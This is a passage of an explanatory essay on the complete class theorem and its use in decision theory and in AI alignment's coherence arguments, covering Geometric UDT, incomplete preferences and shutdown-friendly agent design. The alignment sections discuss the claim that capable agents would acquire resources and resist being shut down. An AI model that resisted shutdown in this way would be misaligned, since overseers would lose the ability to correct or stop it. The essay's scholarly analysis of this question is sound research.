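| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The person pays twice and then stops. As the essay points out, a fixed prior can still justify a policy like this, but its weights come from the bargaining, so a fair coin may not get 50–50 odds. Here, paying exactly twice is optimal only under a prior that gives heads a probability of 1/101. Under that prior all six rows tie, because each payment has a 1/101 chance of gaining $10,000 and a 100/101 chance of losing $100. The product rule is therefore still needed to select two payments from the tied options.

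The result also depends on what the parties would get without an agreement, which Demski sets at $0. If they would instead keep the $500, any payment would make the tails side worse off, so it would never agree to one. Demski acknowledges that the side that pays has no motive to bargain here, asks readers to imagine the payments as part of some larger deal, and calls the whole analysis "hand-wavy".

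### Puppies and rainbows

Demski (2025) turns this into a specific proposal in *Geometric UDT* and explicitly relies on the complete class theorem. Its motivating problem grew out of the "nosy" preferences in the 2018 comments, meaning an agent's preferences in one world about what happens in another.

Diffractor had defended such preferences in that thread, arguing that someone looking at a mathematical universe where torture was considered good might reasonably hope for a cosmic ray to reverse the values of an agent there. But Diffractor also worried that, in practice, if a machine is uncertain what people value and chooses its policy in advance, values that are probably not ours could determine part of what happens in our world.

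In Demski's example, a superintelligent machine assigns equal probability to people valuing rainbows and people valuing puppies, and it will find out which within seconds of being switched on. A universe filled with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and one filled with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each set of values concerns only the world where people hold it, making whatever people turn out to value is worth 100 in the rainbow world and 90 in the puppy world. This dominates always making rainbows, which is worth 100 and 0 in those worlds. An updateless machine therefore learns what people want and acts on it.

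Now suppose both sets of values are fully nosy, meaning they give equal weight to what the machine does in the actual world and what it would have done in the other one.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

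No policy in this table dominates another, and UDT recommends always making rainbows, even if the machine learns that people want puppies.

In 2018 Demski thought it plausible that nosiness limits itself, because caring more about other worlds leaves less caring for one's own. Such a limit doesn't change the result here. If each set of values has to divide a fixed amount of caring between the two worlds, every utility in the table halves, and always making rainbows still comes out ahead, by 50 to 47.5. Demski declines to rule out nosy values by giving them a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy. Anyone who cares what happens in an abstract mathematical structure has nosy values.

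Geometric UDT starts from a fallback, the policy an agent would choose if it updated on its observations in the usual way. It then picks the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback, with one gain for each hypothesis about what people value. (A commenter noticed that two losses also have a positive product, so the rule has to exclude policies that do worse than the fallback under any hypothesis.) The chosen policy should be Pareto-optimal. The complete class theorem then implies that it maximises expected utility under some prior, so the agent still counts as following UDT. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, in contrast to the "honest" prior, which describes the agent's actual beliefs.

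In the example, the fallback is to make what people value. No other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the machine keeps to the fallback. The fair prior, which is the one that fits this policy, gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. But all the policies in the table tie at about 94.7 under that prior, so a machine that adopted it without keeping the result of the bargaining could still fill both worlds with rainbows.

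A commenter argued that if both hypotheses are indifferent to which world they are in, the machine may as well make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the odds represent uncertainty about people's true values, and that Geometric UDT is better by those values whatever they are. That is true compared with the fallback, since Geometric UDT doesn't do worse than the fallback under any hypothesis, but not compared with always making rainbows, which is worth 200 to people who value rainbows, while Geometric UDT is worth 100 to them. A policy that was better whatever the true values are would dominate always making rainbows, which is impossible because always making rainbows is optimal for even odds. Demski's case for the fair prior therefore needs another premise, perhaps that avoiding the outcome worth 0 matters more than a higher average.

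The proposal also has a problem with hypotheses that are exact opposites. Suppose utility rises with the number of puppies under one hypothesis and falls at the same rate under another. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the only outcomes that leave neither worse off than the fallback give both a gain of zero. This makes the product zero, however much the other hypotheses gain. The rule therefore ranks the fallback equally with an outcome that is better under all the other hypotheses.

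### Turning down improvements

Demski's suggestion of a non-Bayesian decision theory started from bargainers who turn down some deals that would leave both sides better off. For example, someone faced with a demand for £60 out of £100 could accept it with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise walk away. The person making the demand then averages £48, less than the £50 they could get by proposing an even split. Always accepting the demand would be better for both, giving them £40 and £60 instead of averages of £32 and £48, but sometimes refusing gives the other side a reason to ask for £50.

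Deciding whether to accept another person's demand has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Always accepting dominates sometimes refusing if the states are the possible demands, but not if the states describe how the other person responds to different policies. An updateless Bayesian who expects the other side to anticipate their policy can refuse unfair demands on ordinary expected-utility grounds, so bargaining between people doesn't by itself require a new decision theory.

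To get one, Demski would have to apply the idea to a single agent, with hypotheses in place of people. The 2024 essay moves in that direction with the question of whether a fair prior could mostly ignore Lizard World for being "too greedy". But people moderate their demands when they expect a refusal, and a hypothesis about lizards has no such incentive. Someone who turns down a policy that is better in every state would need a different reason.

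Geometric UDT mostly stays on the efficient frontier, where the theorem applies. Demski departs from the frontier only when a machine considers so many hypotheses that every utility function among them is matched by its exact opposite, which he expects to be common with machine learning. No policy is then a Pareto improvement on any other, so all policies are admissible, as they were when the errors in the hint became part of the state. He tentatively proposes requiring efficiency only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes what people actually value.

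## How the name and common summaries mislead

The word "complete" in the theorem's name describes a set of rules that leaves out nothing worth using. Readers who know the word's other meanings in neighbouring subjects can easily misread the name.

Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of options, but someone who restricts themselves to a complete class of rules may still be unable to rank two rules in it. Logicians call a consistent theory complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. A complete class, by contrast, can leave the choice of rule open. In the umbrella problem without randomisation, always carrying, never carrying and following the forecast form a complete class, and the person still has to choose between them. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard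 as every other problem in it, so "complete" describes the problem rather than the class.

A class is complete only relative to the rules available, so the name does not imply a complete theory of choice either. Suppose there is a second forecaster who is right 95% of the time. Following the new forecast has a risk of 2.4 if it rains and 0.1 if it stays dry, compared with 3.6 and 0.4 for the old forecast. The three old rules are then no longer a complete class.

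The finite theorem that Demski proves is that admissible rules are Bayes-optimal, which isn't strictly a claim about completeness. He defines completeness because the theorems are named after it and he thought leaving it out would be confusing. The claim that the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class is a further one, and it can fail even with two states, as it does for the forecaster who is penalized for being on the wrong side of one half.

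### Two meanings of "Bayes rule"

Statisticians usually call a Bayes-optimal decision rule a "Bayes rule". Demski avoids the phrase because it sounds like Bayes' rule, another name for Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

With a prior of 0.3 for rain, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 0.63 after a forecast of rain. The Bayes rule for that prior is to carry the umbrella only when rain is forecast. A person can follow this rule out of habit without calculating anything, or calculate 0.63 correctly and still break the rule by leaving the umbrella at home.

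The two are connected, though. If π(θ) is the prior probability of state θ, a rule's expected risk is

Σₓ [ Σ_θ π(θ) · F(x | θ) · L(θ, δ(x)) ],

with one bracket for each observation x. What the person does after one observation affects only that bracket, so they can minimise each bracket separately. By Bayes' theorem, π(θ) · F(x | θ) is the updated probability of θ multiplied by the overall probability of x. Minimising a bracket therefore means choosing the action with the lowest expected loss after updating. (If x has zero probability, any action will do.) In counterfactual mugging the sum doesn't split up like this.

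Readers have asked whether the theorem justifies choosing a prior, observing data and maximising expected utility with the updated probabilities. The formula justifies the updating for someone who already wants to minimise expected risk under a prior. The theorem adds only that every admissible rule minimises expected risk under some prior.

### Hammond's consequentialist foundations

Demski's subtitle, "Consequentialist Foundations", may lead readers to confuse his argument with an older one by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) represents a decision as a tree. At some branch points the agent makes a choice, at some a chance event with known probabilities occurs, and at others an uncertain state is resolved.

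Hammond's abstract, on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, gives two main premises. Behaviour must be consistent in subtrees, meaning that a person who reaches some point in a large decision tree does what they would do if the tree began there. The consequences they choose must also depend only on which consequences are possible, not on how the tree is arranged. Their behaviour then reveals a preference ordering that satisfies the independence axiom and a form of the sure-thing principle. If behaviour is also continuous, the person maximises expected utility. Further assumptions, which Hammond calls familiar, yield subjective probabilities and Bayes' rule, meaning the updating formula.

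The earlier choice between a certain $30 and a wheel with an 80% chance of $45 shows how independence is derived. Suppose someone would take the $30. Now suppose two coins are tossed first, and the person gets to choose only if both land heads. Otherwise the game ends. By the first premise they again take the $30, which gives them a 25% chance of $30 overall. Finally, suppose they must commit before the coins are tossed. The possible results are the same as when they chose afterwards, so by the second premise they must commit to the $30. Someone who would take the $30 in the first case and the wheel in the last therefore violates one premise or the other.

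The parent who wants to toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat violates the first premise. If the coin lands tails, the parent gives the treat to Ben, even though they would have given it to Ann if the decision had begun at that point.

Hammond's argument compares what a person does in different decision trees, including trees they may never face, so Manski's complaint about hypothetical choices applies to it. The complete class argument compares whole policies within one problem. In a 1977 paper, Hammond called that approach "metastatic" and observed that reducing a series of decisions to one lasting policy ignores the person's chances to change their mind. He has since said that he regards his 2022 article on avoiding predictably regrettable consequences as an advance on the 1988 paper.

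The word "consequentialist" also has different meanings in the two titles. In decision theory it usually means that a person evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences, which is how *Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines it. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes Hammond's opening remark that this is an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of the modern theory. Hammond's premise about the arrangement of the tree is stronger than that. Demski applies the word to arguments for a principle rather than to how a person evaluates acts.

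### Worse in every state, or only in one

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discusses the theorem in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay against the view that Bayesian methods are always best. He first wrote that every non-Bayesian method is "strictly worse" than some Bayesian one. When a reader told him that this overstated the theorem, Steinhardt called his wording sloppy. The essay now says that the non-Bayesian method performs "at least as poorly in every possible world".

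The stronger wording is correct when everything is finite, if "Bayesian" means optimal for some prior and the prior may rule out states. Suppose no available rule beats a given rule in *every* state. Then the risk set contains no vector lower than that rule's in every entry. A hyperplane separates the risk set from all such vectors, and as before, its weights are a prior for which the given rule is optimal. So if a rule is optimal for no prior, some other rule beats it in every state. That rule is admissible or dominated by an admissible rule, and admissible rules are Bayes-optimal. For example, (2, 2) is optimal for no prior, and the coin toss worth (5.5, 5.5) is better in both states.

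The converse holds because a rule that is better in every state has a lower expected risk under any prior. So in a problem with finitely many states and randomisation, a rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior if and only if no available rule is better in every state. Demski's edited theorem should have had this equivalence. Critch's 2017 theorem uses the same standard of efficiency.

The reader was right about full-support priors. If (1, 1) and (1, 0) are the only actions, (1, 0) isn't optimal for any full-support prior, but it is no worse than (1, 1) in state 1. His own summary has a small error, though. He agreed that the Bayesian methods are exactly the ones on the Pareto frontier, but (1, 0) is optimal for someone certain of state 1 even though it is dominated by (1, 1). His more careful statement, that no non-Bayesian method dominates a Bayesian one, is true. A rule that dominated a Bayes-optimal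 rule would have at most the same expected risk under the same prior, so it would be Bayes-optimal too.

Even the weaker wording fails when there are infinitely many states. For example, when estimating the mean of a normal distribution from a single reading, no Bayesian method with a proper prior does at least as well in every state as simply reporting that reading.

A similar phrase puzzled Luke Muehlhauser, who was looking for arguments for expected utility that don't rely on the usual axioms. Paul Christiano had written in a forum comment that maximising expected utility for an appropriate prior is the only Pareto-efficient procedure, and that any other decision could be changed to get a higher reward in every possible world. Muehlhauser checked several textbooks and found no clear explanation of how the theorem implied this. Christiano replied that Bayesian procedures are those that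 maximise expected utility for some prior, and that for any inadmissible procedure, another does better in all possible worlds.

His original claim about "every possible world" is right in the finite case, for the reason just given. But his description of inadmissible procedures is too strong, because (1, 0) is inadmissible even though nothing beats it in state 1.

Muehlhauser thought the complete class theorem might support expected utility independently of the standard axioms, which he said had suffered "many persuasive attacks". But the theorem starts by assuming that agents have a utility function, and people usually justify that assumption with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) criticises the theorem for this assumption and therefore ranks it below Savage's theorem as a foundation.

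### Swapping a rule for a Bayesian one

Steinhardt still claims too much in a later paragraph of his essay, where he writes that whatever rule he is using, he could "do better by replacing it with some Bayesian decision rule." He can't if the rule is already admissible. For example, no single rule does better in both kinds of weather than following the forecast.

His main complaint there is that the theorem doesn't help anyone find a good rule. He compares Bayesian methods to local optima and says he would rather have a method that is close to the best one without being a local optimum. In the umbrella problem, a dominated rule can have a much lower expected risk than an admissible one. Suppose someone follows the forecast but does the opposite one time in a hundred. Their risk is 3.648 if it rains and 0.412 if it doesn't, and always following the forecast dominates this rule. In a city where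 the prior probability of rain is 0.4, their expected risk is about 1.71, while never carrying an umbrella, which is admissible, has an expected risk of 4.

Steinhardt also objects that the theorem doesn't identify the rule to switch to. This is a little unfair in the finite case, where the proof of completeness includes a method for finding one. But the calculation can be large, since twenty yes-or-no observations have more than a million possible combinations, each of which needs an action. The method also wouldn't change the rule of someone who never carries an umbrella.

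Steinhardt prefers methods that come with a guarantee. For example, a bettor who sees other people's bets before each horse race can, after relatively few races, do almost as well overall as the best of those people, even if there are a billion of them. He also likes minimax rules, and notes that many non-Bayesian methods are Bayesian for some prior, as the minimax rule for the two urns was. He argues that in such cases the prior comes from the non-Bayesian reasoning rather than from the theorem.

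One commenter answered that Bayesianism isn't meant as a toolbox of methods, and that when another method works there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. The theorem offers some support for this, since any admissible method in a finite problem is optimal under some prior. But this would explain little if the only such prior were one that nobody could take seriously.

### Any behaviour and any utility function

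The theorem says that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, given the problem's losses. Those losses are fixed in advance and determine which rules are admissible, so it is also misleading to summarize the theorem as "every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some utility function and some prior." If we could choose the utility function afterwards, we could choose one that gives every outcome the same utility. Every rule, including the inadmissible ones, would then be optimal for every prior, and the theorem would be trivial.

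Less extreme choices lead to the same problem. Defying the forecast is dominated for someone who wants to stay dry, but it can be optimal for someone who uses the umbrella as a parasol. If leaving it at home gives that person a loss of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, defying the forecast is optimal for any prior probability of rain between 1/2 and 16/17.

This matters when inferring people's beliefs from their actions. Suppose a person always carries an umbrella. If getting wet has a loss of 10, as before, their rule is optimal only if they give rain a prior probability of at least 50%. If the loss is 100, a prior of about 7.5% is enough. An observer who doesn't know the loss can't tell whether the person thinks rain is likely or just hates getting wet.

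Some neuroscientists and psychiatrists who model people as Bayesian reasoners cite the theorem as showing that any behaviour is optimal under some prior. This is false because it omits the condition that the behaviour be admissible. No prior probability of rain makes defying the forecast optimal with the original losses, and no prior makes the action (2, 2) optimal once the person can toss a coin.

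The claim becomes true in the umbrella problem if the researcher may also choose how reliable the person thinks the forecast is. Someone who thinks it is right only 20% of the time should do the opposite of what it suggests. That could describe a person who distrusts forecasters well, but the theorem doesn't provide evidence that it does. Someone who thinks the forecast is worthless and gives rain a probability of 0.2 expects a loss of 2 whether or not they take the umbrella. Every rule is optimal for them, so this one set of beliefs fits anything a person might do.

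### A more careful statement

Suppose a decision problem has finitely many states, observations and actions, the likelihoods and losses are given, and the choice doesn't affect the state. If the person can randomise and judges each rule by its expected loss in each state, then a rule is admissible if and only if it has the lowest expected risk under at least one prior that gives every state positive probability. Every other rule is dominated by an admissible one. The prior need not be unique, match the person's actual beliefs or carry over to their next decision, and the person need not have used it to choose the rule.

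## Do the theorems show that capable AI agents maximise expected utility?

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI use the complete class theorem to predict how such systems will behave. Their *coherence argument* is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which sometimes leave it worse off by its own standards than it had to be. Sufficiently capable agents won't do this, the argument continues, so they will maximise expected utility, or at least look as if they do. Proponents often add that such an agent would tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

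Most of the dispute is about the opening premise, the one about dominated strategies, because its defenders present it as a mathematical result.

### How the theorem entered the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, made the best-known case that capable agents maximise expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He gives examples in which inconsistent choices waste something the agent wants. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Trading at a consistent rate would have prevented this.

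Yudkowsky says that his examples are not proofs. For uncertain choices, he writes, "the real argument you're looking for is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem", which he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the site he wrote the essay for, describes what such theorems show in general. If we can't view an agent's behaviour as fitting a consistent preference ordering, the agent must be executing dominated strategies.

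His example for uncertain choices shows why he needs a theorem. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether they play, and a switch sets whether they play for the certain million or the gamble. Before the toss, they pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. The coin lands in their favour, and they pay another penny to switch back to the certain million. They would be two cents richer if they had left the switch alone.

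A commenter on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* (2022) objected that this loss depends on the person reconsidering after the toss. An updateless agent would pay one penny and stop. If the states include the result of the gamble, that policy isn't dominated, because it wins $5 million in some states where leaving the switch alone wins only $1 million. So the agent can keep preferences that violate the independence axiom without losing two cents.

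In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth also relies on the complete class theorem. He doubts that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem should count as a coherence theorem, since it starts with probabilities. He writes that the theorems he has in mind state, roughly, that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or wastes resources.

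### An egg and a wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that nobody has proved this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Thornley grants that the complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences over actions in each state are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

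Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may prefer neither to the other, and may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. Such an agent isn't indifferent, because the extra dollar would then make it prefer the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*. An agent offered the choice has to take something, but taking the album doesn't show that it prefers the album or that it is indifferent.

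A gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It can swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but after making both it has lost a dollar.

The agent doesn't have to make both swaps, though. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

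Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to choose something it likes less than an available alternative. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would force it to take the worse option if B were ruled out for being worse than A, and C were worse than B. But by transitivity C would also be worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse and taken A.

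Yudkowsky objected that one could also say the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that neither looks Bayesian nor pursues dominated strategies. Thornley answered that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024) calls Yudkowsky's response dismissive and inadequate. His request for specific choices was reasonable, though, because we can't predict what an agent will do from a list of its preferences alone.

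### What Thornley and Shah agreed on

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered differently in the comments on Thornley's post. He said that every theorem has assumptions and that an English summary can't list them all. He thought it fair to criticise a summary for leaving out an important assumption, but not to conclude from the omission that the theorem doesn't exist.

To show that coherence theorems exist, Shah proved a small one. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves can bring it back to its starting world with less money, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only circular preferences, which falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah acknowledged that his theorem also assumes completeness, since it starts with a price for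 every pair of worlds.

By the end they agreed that no coherence theorem gets from "no dominated strategies" to "maximises expected utility" without assuming completeness. They thought one does if the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only summarised loosely.

If the theorem in question is the complete class theorem, even their restricted version omits an assumption. Complete and transitive preferences within each state only rank the actions in that state. The theorem also requires the agent to judge gambles by their average utility, which a cautious agent might not do.

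Thornley and Shah also agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous. One has to argue separately that an AI system will have goals. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but they are not coherence arguments.

Another commenter thought that an agent with a gap in its preferences would hardly differ from an expected utility maximiser, so people trying to build the most powerful agent they can would probably get something close to one. Thornley said this could well be right, but that an agent with many gaps can behave quite differently. He was mainly arguing against the idea that the theorems give an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to become an expected utility maximiser later.

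### Two swaps and a committee

An agent that collects fruit can provide the concrete choices Yudkowsky asked for. It always wants more apples and more bananas, but it has no exchange rate between them. It has two of each, and someone will offer it three apples for two bananas, then three bananas for two apples.

| Plan | Apples | Bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 2 |
| Accept only the first | 5 | 0 |
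| Accept only the second | 0 | 5 |
| Accept both | 3 | 3 |

Accepting both swaps dominates refusing both. But neither swap looks like an improvement by itself, because in each one the agent gives up some fruit of one kind.

This is a problem for an idea Wentworth proposed in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. If one member cares only about pepperoni and another only about mushrooms, the committee will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that don't go in a circle, and that it doesn't waste resources.

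In the fruit example, the member who wants bananas vetoes one swap and the member who wants apples vetoes the other, so the committee keeps two of each when it could have had three of each. It can avoid this only by voting on both swaps as a single plan. Wentworth later changed his mind about such agents, and in 2023 he and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

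An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the loss if it looks ahead. Once it refuses the first swap, it has turned down the chance of three apples and three bananas. Under the policy, it must not then end up with two of each, so it has to accept the second swap.

Wentworth came to the idea of committees by studying financial markets. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalls looking for the utility function of an ideal market, because the coherence theorems implied that a system nobody can pump for money should have one. He found that economists had already proved that such a market need not have one. According to *Why Subagents?*, the reason is that trading shifts wealth between people with different tastes, so the market may hold different assets at the same prices, depending on how it reached those prices.

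### Treating each fruit as a state

The complete class theorem can cover the fruit collector after all if apples and bananas replace states, just as people replace states in Demski's version for groups. If the agent judges a gamble by the average number of each fruit it yields, the hyperplane argument shows that every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of those averages.

Let w be the weight on apples and 1 − w the weight on bananas. Accepting both swaps is optimal when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Ending up with only apples is optimal when w is at least 0.6, and ending up with only bananas is optimal when w is at most 0.4. Refusing both swaps is not optimal for any w.

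If the agent is also uncertain about the weather, each plan has four numbers, one for each fruit in each kind of weather, and the hyperplane gives each number a weight. The total weight on a kind of weather acts as its probability, and the ratio of the two weights within it acts as the exchange rate between the fruits. The argument doesn't require that rate to be the same in both kinds of weather, so the agent may act as if a banana were worth three apples in the rain and a third of an apple when it's dry.

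Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, found a similar structure by starting from preferences instead of a single choice. He dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. Preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms can be represented by a set of expected utilities, whose utility scales may vary with the state. At least one member of the set must combine ordinary probabilities with a utility scale that is the same in every state.

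An observer can therefore describe the fruit collector as maximising a weighted sum whenever it makes an undominated choice. If the collector ends up with five bananas, the observer might infer that it values a banana at 1.5 apples or more. But the collector had no such preference and could just as well have taken five apples. No expected utility maximiser with fixed weights would be indifferent between the three undominated plans. It would value all apples and all bananas equally only if it gave the two fruits equal weight, and then accepting both swaps would be better than either.

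Choices can therefore sometimes reveal that preferences are incomplete, though a single choice usually can't. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that people may be unable to compare two options. They show that data on a whole population's choices can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and they apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

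However, an agent with gaps can end up with less of both fruits if it mixes its choices. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between all apples and all bananas, it gets 2.5 of each on average, when it could have had 3 of each for certain. Suppose the two swaps recur a hundred times, with a fresh two of each fruit every time, and the agent cares only about its totals. If it takes all apples in half of the rounds and all bananas in the other half, it gets 250 of each instead of 300. An undominated plan for the whole series must maximise the same weighted sum in every round. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore behave as if it had a fixed exchange rate between the fruits, even if it chose that rate arbitrarily.

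### Petersen's rule and the trammelling worry

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a rule similar to Thornley's policy and proves that it works in a wide range of decisions. Petersen's interest is partly practical, because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. That proposal would be less attractive if gaps made a system waste resources, or if the gaps disappeared over time.

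Under Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, an agent first identifies the plans that are acceptable to it now. It then rules out any that were worse than another of these plans at an earlier point, and picks any plan that remains. The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

Petersen proves that an agent that knows its future options and follows the rule never carries out a plan strictly worse than another available plan, even when chance events intervene. If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If it reasons backwards from the end of the decision, the proof doesn't need this condition, so it covers some problems like Newcomb's. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a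 strict preference.

He calls the worry about disappearing gaps the *trammelling concern*. An agent that follows the rule might end up behaving exactly like one with complete preferences, as the fruit collector does over a hundred rounds.

Petersen answers that we should distinguish what an agent may do from what it actually does. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it was free to choose the water. Similarly, an agent that picks one acceptable plan and follows it hasn't acquired a new preference.

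A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule just "frontloads all the trammelling". This is a fair description of the fruit collector, which trades like an agent with a fixed exchange rate once it has chosen a plan for the hundred rounds. But Petersen is right that it could have chosen a different plan, which may matter to an engineer. If the system was equally free to adopt a plan that lets people shut it down, the theorem doesn't show that it will adopt one that prevents shutdown.

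His answer works less well when an agent faces choices it never imagined, because it couldn't have included them in its original plan. For decisions without chance events, he proves limits on trammelling. If no new options appear, the agent fills in none of its gaps. If new options appear, the number of options the agent can't compare with each other limits how many gaps it fills, however many choices it faces.

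### Disagreement about what is dominated

When an agent's preferences are incomplete, people can also disagree about whether a strategy is dominated. Suppose an agent with a gap between the egg and the album has to choose one of two closed boxes. A fair coin toss decided which box contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then added a dollar to the left box.

The left box offers the same chances of the same prizes, with a dollar more in either case. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent is therefore rationally required to prefer the left box. A rival principle compares the boxes state by state. In one state, the left box has the egg and the dollar, and the right one has the album. In the other, the left box has the album and the dollar, and the right one has the egg. The agent doesn't prefer the left box's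 contents in either state, so this principle allows it to choose the right box.

Treating each prize as a state permits the same choice as the rival principle, because the weights can favour whichever of the egg and the album is in the right box. But those weights would then depend on how a coin landed. If the agent must value the egg and the album the same way in both states and thinks the coin is fair, the left box is better by exactly a dollar. So even someone who is certain that capable agents avoid dominated strategies can't say which box such agents would choose without deciding which comparisons count.

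### Carlsmith's assessment

In his 2022 survey, Joe Carlsmith counted the theorem as a point in favour of expected utility but listed several weaknesses. The theorem takes a utility function as given. It also allows mixed policies, so an undominated agent avoids wasting expected utility, and Carlsmith thought mixed policies would be hard to exclude because the proof needs a convex set. He also warned that the theorem doesn't require an agent to maximise expected utility with the beliefs it has. For example, it doesn't require someone who is 99% sure of dry weather to stop carrying an umbrella.

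Katja Grace suggested an extreme example to Carlsmith, in which a person sits down at their desk and stabs a pencil into their eye. This is undominated if in some possible world the gods will reward it more than anything else. As Christiano also pointed out, almost any behaviour is undominated if there are enough possible worlds. Carlsmith still thought that avoiding dominated options is an unusually clear requirement of rationality, and that in small problems it excludes a large share of the available policies.

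Shah had made a related complaint about coherence arguments in general, that if an agent may value entire histories of the universe, then whatever it does maximises some utility function. Wentworth replied that the theorems do have content once we specify which resources a system uses and how it would behave in other circumstances. A bacterium, for example, needs energy, so we can ask whether it wastes any. Shah agreed about particular systems like this, but he objected to arguing from an AI system's intelligence alone, because that doesn't tell us what the system would count as waste.

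### Choosing a successor

The April 2026 post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* criticises the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function. It offers a theorem without that assumption, based on two axioms about how an agent behaves.

The *consequentialism* axiom concerns an agent that faces a list of actions, each leading to a lottery over a finite set of outcomes. It requires the agent's behaviour, including any randomising, to depend only on that list. An agent that always takes the first action satisfies this axiom, as does one that chooses the lottery whose expected value is closest to 12.

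The other axiom is *reflective stability*. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think like it in that respect. An agent that accepts any good-enough outcome might not be reflectively stable, because it could accept building a maximiser. In the theorem, a leader chooses a successor before anyone knows which decision the successor will face. If some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every possible decision, the leader's choice must give each result the same overall chance as appointing that candidate would.

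The person from the earlier example, who prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45 but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30, fails this test. Suppose this person is the leader, and there is a one in four chance that the successor will have to choose between the $30 and the 80% chance of $45. Otherwise nothing happens. One candidate would take the $30, as the leader would, and the other would gamble. Appointing the first gives a 25% chance of $30, and appointing the second gives a 20% chance of $45. The leader prefers the 20% chance of $45, so they appoint the candidate who would gamble, although they would take the $30 if they faced the choice themselves.

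Under the theorem, an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility in a strict sense that rules out indifference. If two options tie, the agent breaks the tie with a second utility function, then a third if necessary, until only one result remains.

A leader who always tosses a fair coin between tea and coffee shows why. Suppose the successor has an even chance of facing this choice, and otherwise a machine picks tea or coffee at random. A successor who tosses a coin gives an overall 50% chance of tea, and one who always picks tea gives 75%. The leader has to choose the successor who tosses a coin, and so the 50% option. Now suppose the machine always serves tea. A successor who always picks coffee gives a 50% chance of tea, and one who tosses a coin gives 75%. The leader again has to choose the successor who tosses a coin, which is now the 75% option. But both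 cases offer the same two lotteries, so by the consequentialism axiom the leader must choose the same one each time.

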